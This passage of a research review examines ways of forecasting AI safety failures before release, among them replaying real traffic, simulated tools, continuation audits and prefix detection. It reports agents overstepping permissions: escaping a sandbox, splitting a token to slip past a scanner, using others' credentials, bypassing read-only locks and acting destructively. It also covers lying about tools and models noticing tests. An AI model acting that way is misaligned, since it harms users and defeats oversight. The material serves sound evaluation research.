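The final p-value of 0.047 comes from a test that tries all 512 combinations of signs for the nine differences between the methods. Of these, 24 favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the observed signs did. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The simulation is probably better than the challenging prompts, but a line fitted through three points is a weak baseline.

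Against the previous rates, the simulation showed no overall advantage. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. The rates for some of these categories, per 100,000 responses, show why:

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
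| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they increased. The scoring rule weights common categories most heavily, so these two results almost cancelled out. Without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored nearly the same as the previous rates.

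Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the previous-rate baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This is a real advantage, since large changes matter most when deciding about a release. However, selecting these categories favours the simulation, because a baseline that assumes no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. A developer also doesn't know before the release which categories these will be.

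The simulation also predicts whether a rate will go up or down. Over three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92 percent) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54 percent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Counting these ties as misses is fair, because a test on which all models score perfectly can't forecast changes. But without the ties, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, so the evidence that the simulation predicts direction better is weaker than the percentages suggest.

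### The miss on calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the new failure that appeared with GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. The rate instead rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the simulation used about 200,000 responses, the forecast was based on roughly three cases, but chance can't explain the gap, because a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70.

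To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. This separates the total error into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The ratio $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ is the *prefix error*. Both rates come from the same model in the same simulation, so they differ only because the conversations differ. The ratio $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ is the *environment error*. Both of its rates come from the same model and the same source of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from how the simulation runs the model. This comparison is the check suggested earlier for snapshots.

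The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the responses with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. A failure involving the browser would plausibly be especially sensitive to this difference.

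Williams and colleagues had expected the prefixes to be the bigger problem, since GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had helped to write. The prefixes' small effect supports replaying traffic between similar models. It is weaker evidence for models with new abilities, which people might use for different things. Rates also drift while a single model is in use, often by more than they change from one model to the next. The researchers therefore recommend using the most recent traffic, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the drift.

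If a developer simulates both models and compares them, even large environment errors can cancel out, as long as the simulation distorts both models' results in the same way. OpenAI took this approach in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same GPT-5.5 prefixes and forecast, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30 percent less often. The median environment error was still a factor of 1.5. OpenAI had earlier made forecasts for GPT-5.5 by resampling the final responses in GPT-5.4 traffic, but it said it could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old measuring procedure or reruns the new one on the old data.

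### What a single response leaves out

Each simulated conversation ends after one response, so the simulation can't show how the user would react or what the model would do next. A failure that takes several exchanges to develop appears only in conversations where the old model had already come close to it.

The simulated failure rate is the product of the old model's $q$, the probability of reaching a risky decision, and the new model's $r$, the probability of then failing. Suppose the new model is no more likely than the old one to misuse credentials once it finds them, but its replies encourage users to hand over twice as many tasks that involve credentials. The failure rate in use would double, and the simulation would not show the increase.

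Williams and colleagues report that simulating several exchanges didn't noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This may be because most of their categories, such as a hateful message or a made-up fact, fit into a single response. The result is weak evidence about failures that build up over a long conversation.

An agent's response can be much longer. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls between two user messages, and regenerating its response means sampling all of that work. The cut is then a proper branch point in an episode, but the simulation has to supply realistic results for every tool call.

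### Simulated tools for coding agents

Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex with GPT-5.4, cut each one before the final response, and had GPT-5.5 continue from there.

They could not simply connect GPT-5.5 to the real tools. The repositories, servers and web pages had changed since the original session, and restoring all of them exactly is practically impossible. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also leak secrets or delete data during the test, which are the very harms that the test is supposed to forecast. So another language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the tool results. It could draw on four sources:

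- **The original trajectory.** If the agent makes the same call as in the recorded session, it gets the same result. This also reproduces errors such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The codebase at the time of the session.** A container holds the code, including files not yet saved in version control. The simulator can run commands there and return the real output if they don't need the network.
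- **A database of past tool calls and their results**, which shows what the output of a given tool normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

In the credential audits of Lim and Neo, the auditor's output determined whether a credential existed. Here, that depends mostly on the recorded files.

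To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated ending passed as real in 11.6 percent of comparisons with no extra sources and in 49.5 percent with all four, where 50 percent would mean the judge was guessing.

A better judge might notice flaws in a simulation that scores almost perfectly against another judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings passed as real about 42 percent of the time. A simulator can also be realistic on average but unrealistic in the rare situations that lead to failures. For example, it could write convincing results for thousands of ordinary commands and still get permission errors wrong.

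Comparing failure rates is therefore a better check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own prefixes with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions, though OpenAI describes the simulated rates as only just within the error bars. In a second check, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

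OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison of two models from the same branch points. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued 54,218 recorded Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

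These rates, 0.135 and 0.063 percent, apply to tasks inside OpenAI that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could restore. OpenAI treats them as a signal about internal use, not as a measure of safety outside the company.

### Whether the models notice

A replayed conversation contains a real user's words, so it should look less like a test than an invented scenario does. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model to classify each trajectory as real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*.

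| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The difference from conventional tests is very large. Much of it comes from obvious clues in the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py".

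Models suspected a test less often in the simulation than in real use, which is a little odd. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens less often when the simulation doesn't imitate tools. If so, the figure is lower because the simulated environment lacked tools.

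In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own traffic. A forecast needs a new model to continue an older model's conversations, and the new model might recognise that the prefix is not its own. The Astra comparison did use older prefixes. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of trajectories and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. Some of this gap may come from the models rather than the replay, because a mixture of other models produced the original sessions. Settling this would require measuring Astra's rate in real use.

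Awareness of the test could have made Astra look safer than it is. When OpenAI left out all tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but leaving out those tasks doesn't remove cases where the model was aware of the test and its reasoning didn't mention it.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

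Only the developer has access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outside auditors could use the same method with public data. They repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to publication. GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each wrote a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations.

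The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

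In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and looked at where it fails. The error was below a factor of about 11 for 95 percent of the estimates. Using WildChat, they found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model in the original conversations had done it. But in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a chatbot for common failures, but not to estimate how often a coding agent misuses credentials.

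WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, since anyone can run any model on it. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Anthropic researchers had also tested 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates high-stakes test conversations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that behaviour in ordinary conversations is evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll think it may equally mean that common, minor failures determine both rankings. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same ranking.

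### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI also makes tests from failures it has already seen, to answer a different question. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one session, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. In another, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an authentication token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran.

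OpenAI paused access to the model and used these failures to develop adversarial evaluations. It doesn't describe restoring a state from one of the failures and sampling continuations from there, so the evaluations may instead use scenarios that resemble the failures.

Separately, OpenAI replayed a small number of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, partly because of chance and partly because the environments couldn't be reconstructed perfectly. This is acceptable for testing a monitor, since the aim is to produce misbehaviour for it to catch.

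Neither kind of test can give a base rate for failures, because OpenAI chose situations that had already led to them. The Astra system card contains two tests with this limitation. One starts immediately after an automatic reviewer has blocked an agent's command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The other gives agents extremely hard hacking problems, with an easier target within reach that they aren't authorised to attack. OpenAI developed it after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on similar problems. In runs without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

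The 5 percent is an estimate of $r$, and the missing factor is $q$. If the reviewer refused a command in one session in 200, and the refusals in the test were typical, GPT-5.6 Sol would try to get around one in about 0.025 percent of sessions. OpenAI could estimate $q$ by counting the refusals in its own logs, so this kind of test is more useful than one that starts from a situation that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

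### Oversampling the risky cases

Williams and colleagues suggest using the stratified sampling described earlier to find failures that are too rare for uniform sampling. This would mean drawing risky prefixes more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They leave this for future work and report no experiments with it.

Recorded traffic is well suited to this because the developer can count the prefixes of each kind. In their example, a failure occurs once in ten million responses. Suppose a classifier flags one prefix in a thousand, and 90 percent of failures follow flagged prefixes. The failure rate after flagged prefixes is then about 1 in 11,000. A hundred thousand continuations of flagged prefixes would contain about nine failures, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of about 33 percent. A million uniform samples would have only about a 10 percent chance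 of containing even one failure.

The developer would have to run the classifier on 100 million user messages to find that many flagged prefixes, but could instead take several continuations from each of a smaller number. People would have to check every failure the graders flag, because false alarms could easily outnumber nine real failures. The classifier can also only select from conversations that have taken place. If a new model gains a tool its predecessors lacked, the old traffic contains no prefixes in which it could misuse that tool, and no weighting can correct for that.

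## Audits that continue recorded sessions

Replaying traffic shows what a new model does in situations that users create. Users rarely create one where the model's credential is rejected and it could use a colleague's instead, and an outside tester may have only a few hundred public sessions. A continuation audit also starts from a real session, but a second model then steers the session towards a chosen situation. This produces enough cases to study, but the results no longer show how often the situation leads to failure in ordinary use.

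### How a continuation audit works

Lim and Neo call the model under test the *target* and the written description of the scenario the *seed*. For each recorded session they do the following:

1. A language model reads the session and the seed, and picks the point where the scenario could begin most naturally. It can cut only where the agent has finished its turn and the user would speak next.
2. The auditor reads the prefix and the seed. It then plays the user and writes the tool results, for at most three exchanges with the target.
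3. The judge scores only what the target did after the cut.

The model that picks the cut can see the rest of the session, which could introduce hindsight selection. This selection probably matters little here, because the temptation comes from the seed, not the recorded ending. The auditor's instructions are to observe without hinting at the bad behaviour, applying pressure, or trying again if the target behaves well.

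The sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions. Lim and Neo kept sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the user wrote in English and the agent wrote all the code. They dropped any with known misbehaviour. They drew 100 of the remaining 716, with at most four from any repository, because a random draw would have taken about 30 from a single one. Three models each continued all 100 sessions once in each of three scenarios, which makes 900 audits.

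### Whether the continuations look real

Lim and Neo measured realism with the *realism win rate*, which Anthropic had used for coding audits. A judge sees an audit transcript next to a real one and says which is real, and the win rate is how often it wrongly picks the audit. Lim and Neo compared 90 audits, based on 10 of the sessions, with 30 other real sessions. The audits had a win rate of 42 percent, and the 10 original sessions had a win rate of 43 percent against the same 30, so continuing the sessions barely reduced realism. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 1.5 points better. When the auditor had to invent the whole scenario, the win rate was 29 percent.

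Each audit transcript includes the real prefix, which weakens this result. The judge may have recognised the real text and overlooked a slightly artificial ending. OpenAI's test of its simulated tools was harder in this respect because it gave the judge the same prefix with two different endings.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had written the user messages and tool results, was also the judge. Stronger judges are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the target itself judged audits invented from scratch, and the win rate was 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 percent with GPT-5.5. That study used different scenarios and comparison transcripts, so the judge alone doesn't account for the gap between these rates and 29 percent.

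They also tried two ways of making audits more realistic. In the first, a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's messages and picks the most realistic version. This raised the win rate from 10 to 26 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 7 percent for Opus 4.8, but the audits followed their seeds less closely. The second runs the target inside a coding agent's real software, whereas Lim and Neo used only a short imitation of Claude Code's system prompt. On coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 3 percent for Opus 4.8.

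### Failure rates in the three scenarios

The scenario affected the failure rate far more than the model did.

| Scenario | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 audits | Model with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's credential | Using it without permission | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Only questions | Changing files when the user has only asked questions | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |
| Locked file | Getting around a file's read-only protection | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

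In the scenario with only questions, Kimi K3 failed 31 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 15 times. These counts depend on Lim and Neo's strict rule that even edits to comments or documentation are failures. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three because the agent had made only such edits. Lim and Neo estimate that only 55 percent of the flagged cases would remain failures under that person's reading, though ten checks are too few for a precise estimate. In the other two scenarios, the person agreed with the judge in every case they could decide.

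The rates for the locked file may be very high because an agent that can't write to a file thinks the permissions are broken and that fixing them is part of the job. Lim and Neo therefore repeated this scenario from the same 100 cuts, with a rule added to the project's instructions that read-only files must not be edited or have their permissions changed. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 audits.

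The 95 percent interval for Kimi K3 is 8 to 21 percent, while zero failures in 100 audits are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, so the difference between the models is real. But the 13 cases vary in seriousness. In one, Kimi K3 noted the rule, wrote "I need to work around it", and tried several tricks with the version control system. In another, it changed the permissions by reflex, reread the rule, and left the file alone. Both count as failures, so deliberate defiance occurred in fewer than 13 percent of the audits.

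### What one continuation per cut can't show

Thirteen failures from 100 cuts could mean that Kimi K3 always breaks the rule in 13 of the sessions and never in the others, or that it breaks the rule 13 percent of the time in every session. One continuation per cut isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. They call for different responses, because in the first case a developer could look for what triggers the behaviour in those 13 sessions.

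Running a second continuation from each cut would show whether the failures are concentrated in particular sessions. If the same 13 sessions always fail, 13 cuts would fail twice, compared with about 1.7 on average if every session has a 13 percent chance of failing. One continuation per cut is still a good design for estimating the average failure rate, as in the earlier calculation for prefixes that are easy to obtain.

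Comparing models from a single cut is also unreliable, partly because of chance and partly because the auditor writes new messages and tool results for every run. Two models that start from the same cut may therefore face different situations when they make the decision.

The rates are conditional on the scenario because the auditor creates it in every session. As with OpenAI's tests built from incidents, each rate estimates $r$ but leaves out the factor $q$, the chance that an ordinary session reaches the situation.

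For the locked file, a tester could estimate $q$ by counting read-only errors in SWE-Chat. Even then, the product would be right only if the auditor's version of the situation resembles the natural ones. In this scenario, the auditor has the agent plan the change to the file in detail before it discovers the lock, which may make the agent more likely to keep trying to finish than if it had found the lock at the start of the task.

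### Anthropic's audits from internal sessions

A developer can start audits from its own staff's sessions, which are closer to the use it worries about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes two ways to do this.

The first is part of a broad audit with about 1,450 scenarios, each of which two auditor models pursued separately. For 86 of the scenarios, the audit started from real internal sessions that an automated screen had picked for offering especially good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. The screen selects by opportunity and not by what the agent did, so it doesn't favour sessions in which an earlier model misbehaved. The sessions are still deliberately unrepresentative, so a failure rate from them would apply only to unusually tempting situations.

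Across the whole audit, Anthropic found few examples of even debatably concerning behaviour that Mythos 5 initiated itself. This is only weak evidence about the 86 scenarios, because they make up 6 percent of the total and would barely affect an average. In one failure that closely resembled the credential scenario, Mythos 5 had to open a pull request, found the usual tool blocked, and used another employee's GitHub token after remarking that this was "ethically questionable".

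The second method is closer to plain resampling. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a production database. It cut each session just before that act and let several models continue for up to eight actions. It chose this limit because, in preliminary runs, fewer than 2 percent of continuations had their first destructive act after the eighth action. When an agent read a file that had also been read in the original session, the simulation returned the real contents. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all other tool results, using a long description of each session's environment to keep them consistent across runs.

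Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive acts also tended to affect more, for example a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic says destructive behavior remained rare and that it flagged only 1 to 2 percent of sessions. If that is the share of continuations, it is surprisingly low, since every prefix had once led to a destructive act. It would mean that most of those acts had been unlikely even just before they happened, or that the simulation left out something that had prompted them.

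These prefixes clearly involve hindsight selection, and Anthropic observed that models act destructively more often when they continue prefixes from their own failures. To reduce this bias, Anthropic collected prefixes from several Claude models and averaged the results over the sources. In the earlier example of two equally safe models, each would have a rate of 14.7 percent, the average of 18.4 percent on prefixes from its own failures and 11 percent on prefixes from the other's. This makes the comparison fair, but both rates are still overestimates.

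Averaging works less well if one model's failures are concentrated in fewer situations, because its own prefixes then raise its failure rate more. It also favours any model that supplied no prefixes, which will usually be the newest one.

### Rollback in Petri

In Anthropic's broad audit, the auditor can also rewind a conversation and try something else. Petri, a public audit tool maintained by the non-profit Meridian Labs, has the same feature. *Petri Concepts*, the tool's documentation, calls it *rollback*. It returns the target to an earlier point and removes the abandoned branch from the target's memory but not from the auditor's.

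This restores less than a snapshot does. Petri's auditor invents the tool results, so the condition of the files and services exists mainly in the auditor's memory, and rollback doesn't reset that. A second branch can therefore contain an environment that the auditor has shaped in light of the first. (Petri also has to avoid handing the target's old reply back from storage. Meridian Labs solved this by storing replies separately for each branch, so that identical text can still lead to a new response.)

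The auditor decides when to roll back, and its instructions often tie the decision to the outcome. In the documentation's example, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants support for reckless plans. The auditor's seed instruction is to roll back liberally when the target declines or is lukewarm. *First audit*, an older Petri tutorial, also tells testers to branch where the target hesitated or refused. An auditor might also roll back when the target says it suspects a test. The number of branches depends on how the target behaves, and the failure rate depends on how the tester combines the branches.

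Suppose the target has a 10 percent chance of failing each time it continues from a given point. One auditor always runs five branches. Another rolls back only after good behaviour, and stops at the first failure or after five branches. The table shows the average failure rate that each scoring method gives.

| What the tester scores | Always five branches | Stops at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
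| First branch | 10% | 10% |
| Average within each audit, then over audits | 10% | 20% |
| Last branch | 10% | 41% |
| Worst branch | 41% | 41% |
| All failures divided by all branches | 10% | 10% |

The worst of five branches is a failure with probability $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. For the auditor that stops at the first failure, the last branch is also the worst one. Averaging within each audit gives 20 percent because an audit that fails immediately has only one branch and counts as a failure rate of 100 percent:

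$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{1}{k}\,(0.9)^{k-1}(0.1) \approx 20\%.$$

Dividing all failures by all branches works in this example only because every starting point is equally dangerous. With the earlier mix of starting points, which lead to failure 2 or 20 percent of the time, pooling the branches of the auditor that stops early gives 9.4 percent instead of the true 11, because the safer starting points receive more branches. Counting only the first branch from each starting point still gives 11 percent. The auditor also wrote only that branch without knowing how the target had responded, so a tester who wants a rate should use the first branches and treat the others as a search for failures.

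If the auditor rolls back whenever the target mentions a test, and the tester scores only the last branch, the audit will seem to show almost no evaluation awareness. A low count of such remarks is weak evidence of low awareness unless it includes the abandoned branches.

Petri's judge reads all the branches as one numbered record, with the branch points marked, and gives a single score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behaviour. In the documentation's example, the target receives a 6 for sycophancy because it helped after the auditor softened the request. This score doesn't correspond to any of the rates in the table. It also disadvantages models that often refuse, since each refusal can prompt the auditor to try again.

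Ahlqvist and colleagues switched rollback off for their main experiments, then tested it with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. They judged every branch separately. Audits of Sonnet 4.6 had a median of eight branches. Among branches that did not stray from the seed, the most concerning one in each audit averaged 0.36 on a severity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for audits with a single branch. Picking the worst branch explains part of this gap, but the branches were also much longer than the ordinary audits, which gave the target more time to misbehave.

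Later branches followed the seed less closely, so those that strayed from it had to be excluded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first branches scored 0.85 to 0.88 for following the seed, while the fourth and later branches scored only about 0.43 to 0.52. Some of these later branches were incomplete, and in others the auditor seems to have treated its job as done and started to improvise.

Choosing a branch by a noisy score also exaggerates that score, just as choosing the biggest drops exaggerates their size in the search for cliffs. When Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the most realistic of Sonnet 4.6's branches, it won 26 percent of the comparisons they had used to choose it and 18 percent of others. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 4.6 and 1.6 percent. Ordinary audits scored 2.0 percent, so the apparent improvement for Opus 4.8 was entirely due to chance.

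### Whether models notice a foreign prefix

Claude models wrote every prefix in the continuation audits, but none of the three targets was a Claude model. If a target detects that another model wrote its side of the conversation, it may behave differently from a model continuing its own work. Lim and Neo searched for remarks about being tested, but not for signs that a target had detected the switch.

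In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text inserted in their name. They wrote 1,527 questions offering a harmless choice, such as tea or coffee, because a model that rejects a harmful statement may only be following its safety training. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other option. The text appeared in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

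The study measured *detection* and *resistance*. Detection is whether the model says, when asked afterwards, that some of its earlier text wasn't its own. Resistance is whether it moves away from the inserted position, whatever it says about the source. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. Only four of the eight models in the main comparison detected insertions better than chance.

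The two measures often disagree, as these results for Opus 4.5 show:

| Inserted text | Disowns it but follows it | Departs from it without disowning it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

An agent's prefix consists of complete earlier turns. When the foreign text was in complete earlier turns, Opus 4.5 often returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign, so asking a model about its prefix would miss much of the effect. This fits the earlier finding that a model often ignores sentences it would not have written itself. However, resistance doesn't prove that a model has noticed anything, because a model with a firm preference may return to it anyway.

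In a separate test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling the replacements from the originals. Given a random pair of one replaced and one original turn, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Searching transcripts for such remarks will therefore find very little, even if models can detect replacements.

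The results on long coding trajectories depended on superficial clues. Opus 4.5 did well on coding trajectories and near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to label a trajectory as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 labeled nearly every trajectory as not its own, including most of its own successful runs. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5's answers cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

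### Tests that start from misbehaviour

The problem is most serious in tests where the prefix shows the agent misbehaving and the tester wants to know whether the target will continue the misbehavior. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about such prefixes after it had continued them, in 88 percent of cases it said that the earlier messages weren't its own. A model that stops because it attributes the earlier actions to someone else might not stop if it had taken them itself, in which case the test would make it look safer than it is.

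The 88 percent figure lacks a control, though. A fair control would use misbehaviour that Opus 4.5 had really produced, but examples are hard to obtain. Without them, it is unclear whether the model recognises text it didn't write or disowns any misbehaviour, including its own. The figure also doesn't show that disowning the messages changed what the model did next.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran for Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 actively continued such behaviour 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 may be more willing to persist in misbehaviour or less inclined to treat the prefix as foreign. The institute considers the increase noteworthy but stresses that such a prefix may never occur in use.

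### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use prefixes that the target wrote itself. But a new model has few real sessions, and even an older model has few prefixes from rare failures. Selecting prefixes from the target's own failures also reintroduces the selection bias that Anthropic found.

Another remedy is to make foreign text look like the target model's own. Testers can inspect the exact text that reaches the model and remove stray formatting. They can also rewrite the prefix in the target's style. Wang and colleagues found that imitating a model's own responses reduced detection. But style had little consistent effect on resistance, so the model may no longer identify a rewritten prefix as foreign but still depart from what it implies.

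Testers can also measure the effect instead of trying to remove it, by running the target on ordinary prefixes of its own and on similar ones from the other model, then comparing the failure rates. The difference is the prefix error from OpenAI's replays, which was small when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations. Those models come from one developer and probably write alike, so the result may not carry over to Kimi K3 continuing a session recorded with Claude.

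Testers who also want to ask the target about its prefix should wait until the continuation has ended. Wang and colleagues found that warning models beforehand made them detect and resist more insertions, but also made them more likely to deny having written their own text.
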